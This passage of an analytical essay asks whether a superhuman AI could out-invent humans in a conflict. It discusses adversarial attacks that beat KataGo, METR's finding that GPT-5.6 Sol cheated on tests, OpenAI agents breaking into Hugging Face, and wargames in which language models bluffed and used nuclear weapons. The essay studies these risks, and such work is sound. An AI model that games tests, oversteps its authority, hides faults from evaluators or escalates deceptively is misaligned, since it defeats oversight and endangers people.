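Vanessa Kosoy objected in the same discussion that the essay misapplies chaos theory. In many chaotic systems, the effects of the starting point eventually disappear, but she pointed out that wealth and technology have kept growing over long periods without settling down. A co-author replied that a simple rule can predict the steady growth and that everything else is noise in the long run. This is a reasonable answer about forecasting but a less convincing one about power. Even if two rivals both predict that economies will grow, the one whose economy grows faster can end up with the larger army.

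The AI may not need to see far ahead. A third commenter suggested that a superintelligent AI would avoid long, complicated plans if it had no advantage in them, and would make short, simple ones instead, such as breaking into computer networks. A reader of Barak's blog argued similarly that the AI has to find only one strategy that gives it a significant advantage, so the authors need to explain why no strategy would. The attacker in the forest example didn't need a ten-year forecast, only one good route and a few days of surprise.

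Barak and Edelman agree that AI will become better than people at short tasks with checkable results, and one of them counts hacking as such a task. Their case therefore depends more on humans having equally good tools for defence than on unpredictability.

### More moves for both sides

A larger set of possible actions gives the better searcher more to find, but it also helps the worse one. Suppose a conflict contains some useful moves that nobody has thought of yet. The AI finds each move with probability 0.3 and the humans find it with probability 0.1, independently of each other.

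| | 10 undiscovered moves | 100 undiscovered moves |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the AI expects to find | 3 | 30 |
| Moves the humans expect to find | 1 | 10 |
| Chance that the AI finds a move the humans miss | 96% | almost 100% |
| Chance that the humans find a move the AI misses | 52% | 99.9% |

If each move adds a little to a side's strength, the larger world favours the AI, whose expected lead grows from 2 moves to 20. If a single surprise can decide the conflict, both sides will almost certainly have one in the larger world, and the side that can use its surprise first may win. The example helps the humans by assuming they have some chance of finding every move. A strongly uncontainable AI has moves that they could not find or even recognise.

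Arbital also notes that a less capable agent can be unpredictable if it searches among options its opponent doesn't consider. Humans might therefore surprise a smarter machine, and a strategy that surprises people isn't necessarily good.

The weaker side can sometimes know that a result is impossible without having imagined every way to attempt it. Yampolskiy quotes the example that even an arbitrarily intelligent agent should not be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemicals, because people know the rules of chemistry precisely. People understand human psychology much less well, and new ways to exploit it have often surprised them. Nobody in the 10th century could have foreseen the methods of the 20th, although people had human brains in both. A defender can therefore trust a locked steel door more than a guard who might be persuaded to open it.

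### Practice without fighting a war

The premise about practice fits AlphaZero better than it fits language models. Barak and Edelman wrote that the most exciting recent progress in AI had come mainly from other methods, such as training a model to predict the next piece of a text. They estimated that an average worker reads or hears about 2 million tokens (short pieces of text) a year. They expected future systems to train on roughly a trillion tokens, which they said would take a worker 5 million years, though their figures give 500,000.

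A system trained in this way can learn from accounts of thousands of past conflicts. It can also practise parts of a conflict, for example by attacking a copy of the software that its opponent uses. But the accounts only describe moves that people have already made. An AI that has read about past surprise attacks may be good at inventing new ones, but it still has to find out whether they work.

### Testing an idea takes time and resources

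In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. They think the main difficulty in designing new forms of life is understanding DNA, and their "best wild guess" is that a superintelligent AI would need less than a week to understand it. If they are right, an AI could do most of the work of creating a devastating new weapon by thinking.

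Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, points out a tension in their argument, because they also say that nobody can predict the details of what evolution or AI training will produce, "no matter how clever you are". The reviewer thinks the same is true of living things, battles and elections. A smarter person can choose better experiments, but still has to carry them out, which is slow.

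The atomic bomb supports the reviewer on this point, since Los Alamos could not rule out its first plutonium design by thought alone. Similarly, someone who understood air conditioning perfectly would still need metal pipes, a pump and a source of power to cool the 11th-century house. Computer code is an important exception, because an attacker can often test it in seconds.

The reviewer also points out that chess players start with equal forces, so a small difference in skill can decide the game, whereas an AI trying to seize power would start with far fewer resources than governments and large companies. Enrico Fermi and Alan Turing helped to win a war, but neither gained much political power. Their example is a fair reason not to equate intelligence with power, but it is weaker evidence about an AI that wants power, since neither man was trying to take over his country.

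The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a point similar to the horizon argument in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because these events depend so much on chance. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept this and still expect the AI to win, if it can find a plan that does not depend on such forecasts.

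### How a weak program beat a superhuman one

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones and capture enemy stones by surrounding them. Computers have played it better than the best humans for years. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. They trained a second program to find KataGo's weaknesses by playing against a fixed copy of it. The attacking program had access to the moves KataGo's neural network rated highest in any position, but not to the network's inner workings.

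The first attack tricked KataGo into ending the game too early. It won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without searching ahead. Training the attacker took 0.13 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing while that could still affect the result, and the attacker lost all of the next 1,000 games.

They trained another attacker against the repaired version. It led KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent, often until one move before the capture. The attacker won 97 per cent of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move, enough to make it much stronger than any human. With 10 million positions a move, which would take over an hour on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72 per cent of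 50 games.

The attacking program loses to amateurs at Go. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the trick by studying its games and, without computer help, won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat almost anyone.

KataGo's developer responded by adding ring positions to the program's training. Later versions easily beat the original attacker, but the researchers trained new attackers that beat those versions. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others. One put KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a weakness and KataGo learned to resist it. The other was a new Go program built with a vision transformer, a different kind of neural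 network, in case KataGo's design was to blame. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI, also gives the figures for December 2023.

| Program under attack | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo trained on ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same version | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo with further training, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
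| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Each version of KataGo faced an attacker trained or adapted to beat it, and all the attackers in the table used some form of the ring trick. Another attacker found a different weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. This attacker won 91 per cent of games against the December 2023 version when KataGo examined 512 positions a move, but did worse when KataGo searched more.

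The defences made attacks harder but didn't stop them. One new attacker beat the nine-round version in 81 per cent of games at 512 positions a move, but only 4 per cent at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues think a Go program might become fully secure if it trained against enough different attacks. They also expect security to be harder to achieve in open-ended settings than in Go.

### How far the Go results apply to other AI systems

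The attackers kept to the rules of Go, which makes the experiments even stronger support for the horizon argument's premise about practice. KataGo had played an enormous number of games under exact rules and still failed in positions that those games had rarely produced. An opponent that changed the rules could take it much further from what it had practised.

The same results support the search argument. People had used and studied KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before their programs did, even though humans could easily use the ring trick once they had seen it.

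There are several reasons to be cautious about applying this to a more general AI:

- KataGo did not learn between games, so the same trick worked again and again. An AI that could work out why it had lost might fall for a trick only once.
- The attackers trained against a copy of KataGo. People fighting an AI would have the same opportunity only if they had a copy of it, although Wang and colleagues suggest that attackers could develop a trick on a public system and use it against a private one.
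- Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the weakness comes from learning only by playing against oneself, which is not how language models mainly learn. But they also note that image-recognition systems and language models fail badly when someone designs an input to mislead them.
- A Go player can try a trick, lose and start another game. Humans who tried the wrong trick against a hostile AI might not get a second attempt.

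## Does strategic inventiveness rise with general intelligence?

The search argument depends on the assumption that a more intelligent AI would also be better at finding moves its opponents had missed. Strategic inventiveness is the ability to find a rule change that helps one's side and make it work, and it has three parts. NewCleaner's owner had to think of the van, judge whether enough people would pay to have their clothes collected, and persuade investors and a driver to go along with it. People can be good at one part and bad at another. French commanders in 1940 had thought of an attack through the Ardennes but misjudged how fast it could move. Ida Noddack suggested that uranium nuclei might split but didn't get anyone to test the idea.

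People who do well in one kind of mental test, such as vocabulary, tend to do well in others, such as completing a pattern of shapes. Psychologists treat whatever the tests have in common as a single ability, which they call general intelligence. Researchers have no agreed equivalent for machines, so this section starts with people.

### Do intelligent people have more original ideas?

The usual test of creativity asks people to list unusual uses for an object such as a brick. In 2005 the psychologist Kyung Hee Kim combined 21 studies with 45,880 participants and found an average correlation of 0.17 between intelligence and creativity scores. A correlation of 0 means two scores are unrelated, and 1 means they rise together perfectly. In 2021 Gerwig and colleagues updated the work with 112 studies and 34,610 people and found a correlation of 0.25.

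That correlation is weak. If both scores follow a bell curve, the more intelligent of two people picked at random would also be the more creative about 58 per cent of the time. The correlation was higher, at 0.31 to 0.37, when testers told people to be creative and scored the answers for originality.

Gregory Park, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow (2007) followed 2,409 people who had scored in the top 1 per cent on a university entrance test by the age of 13. More than 25 years later, the higher scorers within this group had produced more creative work, such as patents and books. Intelligence therefore still made a difference among people well above an IQ of about 120, the point where some psychologists have suggested it stops helping. A patent is also closer to a rule change than a list of uses for a brick is, because the inventor has to describe something that works.

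### Judging what an opponent will do

In one guessing game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to 70 per cent of the average wins. Someone who expects the others to pick around 50 should go lower. But the others may reason the same way, so he should go lower still. If everyone repeats this reasoning indefinitely, they all pick 0.

The economists David Gill and Victoria Prowse (2016) had 780 students play ten rounds in groups of three after taking an intelligence test. Higher scorers picked numbers closer to 0 and won more money. They also reasoned further ahead when their opponents were high scorers, but low scorers did not adjust to their opponents.

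Intelligence clearly helped these students predict each other, but all they could do was pick a number. They couldn't, for example, offer the person at the next desk a share of the prize in return for help. The experiment tested judgement within fixed rules, and a commander judging an untried kind of attack has much less information to work with.

### Who gets to carry out a plan

Most Swedish men born between 1951 and 1980 took a written intelligence test for the army at 18 or 19. Psychologists then interviewed those who scored at least 5 out of 9 and rated their leadership potential on the same scale, considering qualities such as perseverance and emotional stability. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) matched these scores to the men's later careers.

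| Occupation in 2011 | Intelligence | Leadership | People in the occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Municipal councillors | 5.9 | 5.8 | 8,870 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 6.4 | 247 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 | 320 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 6.1 | 6,825 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 6.4 | 6,885 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 6.8 | 1,470 |
| Political scientists | 6.8 | 5.8 | 306 |
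| Doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 | 29,514 |

The last column includes women and older men, who have no test scores, so the averages are based on fewer people. Swedish men scored 5.1 for intelligence on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1.9. Mayors were therefore about 0.6 standard deviations above average, and doctors about 1.2.

Barak and Edelman doubt that AI would have much advantage in long-term strategy. They reprint the intelligence scores and point out that chief executives and politicians score lower than doctors and lawyers but earn more. They take this as a sign that leadership rewards intelligence less than some other work does.

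The scores only weakly support that view. Swedish medical schools choose students largely by their grades, so a high average among doctors partly reflects the entrance requirements. Among chief executives, scores rise from 5.8 to 6.7 with the size of the company, and among politicians they rise with the importance of the office. Politicians also score higher than their own brothers, so family background cannot explain the whole pattern. But the data cover only who got the job, so they don't measure whether people with higher scores did it better.

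The leadership scores are useful because carrying out a plan usually requires getting other people to act. The correlation between leadership and intelligence was 0.34, which is higher than the overall averages for creativity but far from perfect. The estimate is rough because the psychologists had seen each man's test result before they met him, which probably raised the correlation, and they did not interview the lowest scorers, which probably lowered it.

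Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos (2019) tested cooperation more directly. They sorted students into groups by intelligence and had them play a repeated game in which betraying a partner brings a one-time gain, but lasting cooperation earns more. Cooperation began at similar levels in both kinds of group, then rose to almost 100 per cent in the more intelligent groups and fell in the others. Intelligence made no difference when each game was likely to end soon, which left less time to gain from cooperation.

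In that experiment, intelligent people cooperated with others like themselves. An AI that wanted people to carry out its plans would have to win over partners who were less intelligent than it and might have good reason to distrust it.

### Why the human results may not carry over to machines

All these studies compare people with other people, and a superhuman AI might differ from people far more than they differ from one another. A score of 9 on the Swedish test covers the top 4 per cent, so the cleverest man in a village and the cleverest man in the country may get the same score. A correlation of 0.25 describes the link within the human range, and nobody knows whether it would strengthen, weaken or vanish far beyond that range.

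Selection can also hide the value of intelligence. Suppose a company appoints anyone whose scores for cleverness and charm, each out of 9, add up to at least 14. A candidate with 9 for cleverness needs only 5 for charm, and less clever candidates need more. The cleverer appointees will therefore tend to be less charming, and may do no better in the job. A researcher who studied only the appointees might conclude that cleverness was useless, even though it had helped many of them get appointed.

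These two points make the weak human correlations poor evidence that a superhuman AI would not be inventive, but they don't show that it would be. A machine's abilities may also be related to each other differently from a person's, because developers train it much harder on some skills than on others. A model could be superb at mathematics but poor at understanding why a general might refuse an order.

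### Working out rules that nobody explained

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of computer games that come with no instructions. Players see a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can press a few keys or click on a square. They have to work out what each action does, what counts as winning and how to win. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, the designers accepted a game only if at least two members of the public had finished it the first time they saw it.

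To score an AI on a level, the formula divides the number of actions a good human player needed by the number the AI needed, then squares the result. If the person finishes in 10 actions and the AI takes 100, the AI gets 1 per cent for that level. Trial and error therefore lowers the score, and an AI can score low even if it finishes many levels.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. That run used the standard harness, the software that shows the game to a model and carries forward any notes the model keeps. Astra scored 99.9 per cent with a different harness, which preserved its earlier reasoning and shortened long conversations.

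Memory made a large difference to scores. Astra still scored 96.7 per cent with the second harness and no extra reasoning, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8 per cent on the standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that this surprised the company, because it credits the same model with solving a longstanding problem in mathematics. Turning on similar memory features roughly tripled Sol's score. A low score can therefore mean that a model forgot what it had already tried, rather than that it could not work out the rules.

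With the second harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the typical successful human player on 96 per cent of levels. It kept notes in a compact shorthand it invented, recording where objects were and how they affected each other. In a separate test that let it write programs, it built tools for each game, including one that compared its predictions with what happened. This is good evidence that an AI can form a theory of an unfamiliar world and check it quickly.

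*How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) asks people to think aloud as they play, because their moves alone don't show whether they are trying to win, experimenting, or both. *DiG-bench* (2026) separates finding the rules from using them by having a model play text games with and without the rules supplied. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed at one game even when it had the rules. The researchers also rewrote the logic of five ARC-AGI-3 games as text, as closely as they could. In these versions, people no longer needed fewer steps than the AI, so some of the original gap may have come from the AI's difficulty in reading pictures made of coloured squares.

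Discovering rules is different from changing them. The rules of an ARC-AGI-3 game are in its code before anyone plays, and no player can alter them. NewCleaner's van gave customers a choice that did not exist until somebody bought the van. The two skills overlap, though. The physicists who found fission discovered a rule of nature, and their discovery later changed war.

The test also leaves out most of the inventiveness that would matter in a conflict. Suppose people need 20 actions to finish a level and an AI finds a flaw that lets it finish in 2. The scoring method caps the AI's credit at little more than a good human player would get. The cap makes sense if the aim is to stop one flaw from distorting the results, but it means that the test barely rewards finding loopholes. ARC Prize says that the games have fixed mechanics and goals and do not represent the open-endedness of the real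 world.

### Open problems in mathematics

An open mathematical problem has no known answer for a model to find, so solving one is closer to invention. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, all produced by an unreleased model. It withdrew three within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A wrong sign had invalidated the argument in one and affected the other two. The company revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

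About 42 per cent of the main results come with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) quotes the mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who expects most of the work to be right or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is worried about the proofs without a Lean check. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands. Solving 372 problems would be a success rate of 12 per cent if the model tried 3,000, and less than 4 per cent if it tried 10,000.

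Several mathematicians suspect that the model also posed some of the problems, because they were very specific or went against what experts believed. If so, it found possibilities that people had not pointed out to it, which is the first part of strategic inventiveness. OpenAI did not answer when *Scientific American* asked about this.

In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen found that the proof checked in Lean did not match the written paper, though Hansen thinks the Lean version is probably a correct solution. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem accused OpenAI of using their data and ideas, which the company denies. Until this is settled, outsiders cannot judge how inventive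 the model was, because they don't know what it started with.

In late October OpenAI announced three more results. One is a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which experts had long assumed was a real limit on how fast any program can solve a certain kind of problem. If the disproof holds up, the model has shown that an accepted rule never existed, which makes this the result most like the surprises in earlier conflicts. Another result concerns Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in physics, but OpenAI has kept the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists decide what to do with it.

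Mathematics suits this kind of search because a wrong answer wastes only computing time and a checker can reject it. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argued in April that AI reasoning works best where a model has plenty of knowledge and an exact way to check its answers. Computer code often meets both conditions. Planning to split an alliance meets only the knowledge condition, since no program can check whether an ally will stay loyal.

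### Ideas that look better than they work

Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto (2024) compared research ideas from people and a language model. They paid 49 experts in language technology to write proposals and had 79 experts review human and AI proposals without knowing which was which. On a scale of 1 to 10, the reviewers gave the AI's ideas 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. For feasibility, they gave the AI's ideas 6.34 and the human ideas 6.61, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

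Si, Hashimoto and Yang then had 43 researchers carry out ideas from both groups. Each researcher was assigned one idea, spent more than 100 hours on it, and wrote a short paper for new reviewers to score. The ratings of the AI's ideas fell much further than those of the human ideas, and the AI's lead disappeared. The earlier reviewers had been impressed by proposals whose weaknesses became obvious only when someone tried them. In this study, the model was good at producing ideas that seemed new but worse at producing ones that worked.

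Some of the ideas may also have been less novel than they seemed. Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to look for copying in 50 research documents written by AI systems. The experts found that 24 per cent of them closely followed existing work or borrowed heavily from it without saying so.

Models also repeat themselves and each other. When Si and his colleagues had their model write 4,000 short ideas on a topic, only about 200 were distinct. Liwei Jiang and colleagues (2025) found similar answers across more than 70 models. In one test, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, and most compared time to a river or a weaver.

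If two armies ask such models for a surprise attack, they may get the same suggestion, and a defender could prepare by asking the same question. This would make it easier for people with ordinary AI tools to predict an AI opponent, but a much more capable model might propose moves that theirs would not. A developer can also generate a huge number of ideas and discard the duplicates, as Si and his colleagues did.

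These studies used models from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may judge their own ideas better. The mathematics results suggest that they do when they can check the answer. No comparable study has had people carry out hundreds of ideas from the newest models in a field where checking is slow.

### Leaving the intended task

An AI can also be inventive in ways its testers do not want. In June, METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol often found flaws in the test or used forbidden methods instead of solving the problem, so the estimate depended on how METR scored those attempts.

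| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It normally counts cheating as failure, which makes sense for an employer who wants working software. The gap between the first and last rows is more relevant to how an AI would behave in a conflict. Sol noticed options that the test's designers did not mean to offer, judged that they would help, and used them. This still counts as cheating rather than changing the rules, because METR could see it and refuse to award the points.

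Sol's cheating rate was the highest METR had found in any public model it had tested the same way. But METR did not think Sol was much more capable than other leading models, so capability alone probably does not explain the rate. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

In July, OpenAI agents went beyond a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would exceed its authority. OpenAI reports that Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without its usual safeguards, and that the more capable Astra never did. Training can therefore make a model less likely to exceed its authority even as its abilities grow.

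OpenAI's result, a score of zero, is encouraging about how Astra behaves, but it is poor evidence of what Astra could do if it had a reason to break the rules. In its June report on Sol, before Astra's release, METR warned that a future model with fewer visible faults might have learned to avoid detection. METR had seen Sol reason at length about being tested.

Sol could also cheat alone, by finding a flaw and exploiting it, whereas Vanuatu needed votes and Guderian needed officers who would drive on without waiting for orders. The tests therefore provide good evidence that AI systems are getting better at noticing possibilities, and at judging them where feedback is quick, but they provide almost no evidence about whether AI systems could get people to carry out a plan.

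## What language models do in wargames and crisis simulations

Armed forces use wargames to rehearse decisions that they cannot practise for real. Players make decisions for each side in a conflict, and an adjudicator, who may be a person, a rulebook or an AI, determines the results. A language model in a wargame faces an opponent who reacts to it, unlike a model working on a mathematical problem. But many of these games restrict players to a list of moves, so they cannot invent their own.

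Studies from 2024 raised concerns that language models escalate conflicts. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models run eight fictional countries, each choosing from 27 actions, and several models tended to escalate. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) reports that those models were more aggressive than the experts and that the scenario's wording greatly affected their choices. He then ran longer games with newer models.

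### Nuclear crises from a menu of 30 options

Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play in pairs as the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One power has more and better nuclear weapons, and the other has a much larger army. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself. The 21 games lasted 329 turns in total.

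On every turn, each model chose from the same 30 options without seeing the other's choice. Eight options were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and one returned all forces to their starting positions. The other 21 ranged from a diplomatic protest through sanctions and conventional attacks to the destruction of cities. Payne gave each option a number, from -95 for surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but the models saw only the descriptions.

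Each model first assessed the situation and forecast its opponent's next move. It then announced a move (its signal) and made a move (its action). The two did not have to match, so Payne could measure bluffing. GPT-5.2's actions roughly matched its signals 75 per cent of the time, Claude's 72 per cent and Gemini's 50 per cent.

Claude's low-level actions, where little was at stake, matched its signals 84 per cent of the time, but 70 per cent of its mid-level actions went further than it had announced. Its opponents could see its recent record but did not adjust. In another game, GPT-5.2 held back against Gemini for 18 turns, then chose a series of nuclear strikes on military targets on turn 19, when Gemini had predicted a conventional attack.

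Payne calls this deception spontaneous because the models bluffed without being told to. But the models submitted an announcement and an action separately, so bluffing was allowed, as it is in poker, and they used the rules skilfully without changing them.

The table shows each model's wins against the other two.

| Model | Games without a deadline | Games with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
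| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

Payne attributes the reversal to GPT-5.2. In a typical game, the model threatened to destroy cities when there was a deadline, but otherwise went no further than moving nuclear weapons closer to the front. He suggests that its training made it reluctant to escalate, and that the prospect of certain defeat overcame this reluctance. The sample is small, and the games with deadlines also used different scenarios. In one of them, each side was told that the other was about to launch a nuclear attack. Payne accepts that he cannot fully separate the deadline's effect from the scenario's.

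At least one side used a nuclear weapon in 95 per cent of the games. A side reached all-out nuclear war three times, and Gemini chose it deliberately in one of them. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme move, and a rule that simulates accidents turned it into attacks on cities. Under that rule, a nuclear-level move has a 5 to 15 per cent chance of becoming one to three steps more extreme.

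### Why no model backed down

No model chose any of the eight concessions. The mildest action any model took was to return all forces to their starting positions, which accounted for about 7 per cent of actions. Payne finds this "somewhat alarming". He suggests that models may learn to escalate more easily than they learn to concede, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

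The scoring offers a simpler explanation. After each turn, territory shifts towards the side that chose the more aggressive option, so a player who concedes loses territory unless the opponent concedes even more. A large enough lead in territory wins the game, and lives lost don't affect who wins. Threats against cities also count for less until somebody has used a nuclear weapon, which gives a losing player a reason to use one.

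The instructions also discourage concessions. One scenario includes a warning that allies will desert a leader who backs down, and another includes the line "success requires decisive nuclear action". The scoring and instructions can't fully explain the models' behaviour, because GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself for 40 turns and neither side went beyond talk of nuclear weapons. But with that scoring and those instructions, the lack of concessions is weak evidence of what a model would do where it could gain from compromise.

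The same scoring leaves little room for inventiveness. The menu includes cutting the opponent off from the world's financial system, but this ranks below a large military exercise however much the opponent depends on foreign banks. A model that thinks of persuading the opponent's insurers to cancel its policies has no way to try it. It can mention the idea in a public statement, but only actions chosen from the menu change who holds territory.

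### Comparing models with students

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with groups of MBA students at American universities. The students had taken part in four simulations, about the Arctic, the Middle East, Taiwan and an American wildfire. Each group represented one country or organisation, and in each round it picked an economic, a security and a political action, each from a list of three to six. The models then chose from the same lists.

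| Model | Same choice as the students, round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 54% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53% | 26% |
| Mistral 3 | 48% | 16% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 46% | 33% |
| Qwen 3.5-Plus | 32% | 27% |
| Grok 4.1 | 25% | 23% |

Picking at random from three to six options would match the students' choices between 17 and 33 per cent of the time, so the second-round figures are hard to tell from guessing. Solopova and colleagues conclude that models update their strategies differently from people as a crisis develops. But the students discussed the results of the first round before they chose again, while each model was prompted for both rounds in a single reply and so had no results to respond to.

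The models, including ChatGPT 5.2, explained their choices mainly in terms of stability, cooperation and avoiding escalation. GPT-5.2 had threatened cities in Payne's games, however. The two studies used different menus, instructions and scoring, and a model's behaviour in one kind of game is clearly a poor guide to its behaviour in another.

Agreement with students is also a poor measure of skill. Nobody scored how good the choices were, so if a model chose better than the students, that would only have lowered its agreement score.

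### Evidence about models, not about people

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) argue against using games between models as a substitute for wargames with people. Planners use wargames to find out how people reason under pressure, but a game between two models only produces data about the models. Human players bring professional habits and attitudes to risk that may not come out in an interview.

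Panda and Reddie also think the escalation is unsurprising. Models learn from strategists, who have written much more about threats and resolve than about how to end a nuclear war. They also learn from the statements of governments, which exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because they want to deter their enemies. This explanation is plausible, but Panda and Reddie acknowledge that any account of why a model chose as it did is uncertain.

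Their objection matters a great deal to a planner who wants to know what Moscow would do, but less to someone asking how an AI would fight, because that person needs data about models. Text games may still not show how a model would behave if it controlled real forces, since it loses nothing by starting a nuclear war in a game.

### Games in which players write their own moves

In 2025, Glenn Matlin and colleagues reviewed 100 studies of AI in wargames and classified the games partly by how much creativity they allow the players and the adjudicator. Payne's game gives neither much room for it, since the players pick from a menu and a formula determines the result. In an open-ended game, players describe in their own words what they want to do, and the adjudicator decides what would happen.

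Snow Globe, a program from In-Q-Tel, uses language models to run such games. In-Q-Tel is a non-profit firm that invests in technology for American intelligence agencies. In 2024, Daniel Hogan and Andrea Brennan described how the program works. In each round, it gives the players the history of the game, and each player writes a plan. The adjudicator reads the plans and writes an account of what happens. The program adds that account to the history, and the next round begins. A person or a model can fill any of the roles.

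*Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025), an article in a CIA journal that gives its authors' own views, describes a game held in April 2025. Six people worked out a response to a fictional international crisis, each with an AI assistant that ran on GPT-4o. They could choose an assistant with a particular temperament, such as the Pacifist, which favoured the least aggressive course, or the Strategist, which focused on the long term.

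Three-quarters of survey respondents said their assistant had suggested a course of action they had not considered. This is what theorists of unawareness mean by discovery, so it is the closest of these results to a test of inventiveness. It is still weak evidence, because probably only four people answered (three-quarters of six is not a whole number). Brennan and colleagues also don't report what the suggestions were or whether they worked, and an idea that is new to a player can be familiar to any experienced diplomat.

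A model can also narrow the choices players see. In earlier tests, a smaller model, Mistral 7B, often steered towards diplomatic negotiation, even when that did not fit its assigned character. A team that relied on it might have considered fewer kinds of action than a team without it.

### The adjudicator decides whether an invention works

Suppose a French general in 1939 had umpired a wargame in which the German player sent tanks through the Ardennes. Like his colleagues, he would have expected such an attack to be slow, so he would probably have ruled that it failed, and everyone would have remembered the move as foolish.

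Something similar reportedly happened when Japanese officers rehearsed the attack on Midway in 1942. The dice gave American aircraft nine hits on the Japanese carriers, but Admiral Matome Ugaki, who was running the game, cut the number to three. About a month later, American aircraft destroyed all four carriers in the real battle.

Wargamers have argued about adjudication for two centuries. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, recounts that officers in the 1820s settled moves with tables and dice, and that many umpires had turned to their own judgement by the 1870s because the tables were too slow. Modern handbooks distinguish several methods:

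- In rigid adjudication, fixed rules decide the result.
- In semi-rigid adjudication, the rules give a starting point that the umpire may change.
- In free adjudication, the umpire relies on professional judgement.
- In an estimative game, several people independently estimate a move's chance of success, and the group uses the median.

A rulebook covers only what its writers thought of, so it works badly when players invent something new. An umpire who isn't bound by a rulebook can rule on anything, but the result then depends heavily on the umpire. For this reason, Stephen Downes-Martin, who led a working group on whether wargames produce valid results, calls the umpire the dominant player.

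### How often an AI judge disagrees with itself

Epstein measured how much the method matters when the adjudicator is an AI. He used an exercise about the break-in at Hugging Face, in which a player states an action's chance of success and the adjudicator turns that into a target for a 20-sided die. He had AI judges rule again on 378 actions from nine games, using the original die rolls.

In one case, the player claimed a 60 per cent chance of success and the die showed 10. Under the rulebook, the target was 9 and the plan's strengths added 2 to the roll, so the action succeeded. When Gemini 3.1 Pro ruled freely, it set a target of 12 and added nothing to the roll, so the same action failed.

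Epstein then had each judge rule a second time to see how often it changed an outcome.

| AI judge | Outcomes changed when it adjusts the rulebook's target | Outcomes changed when it sets its own target |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.1% | 13.5% |

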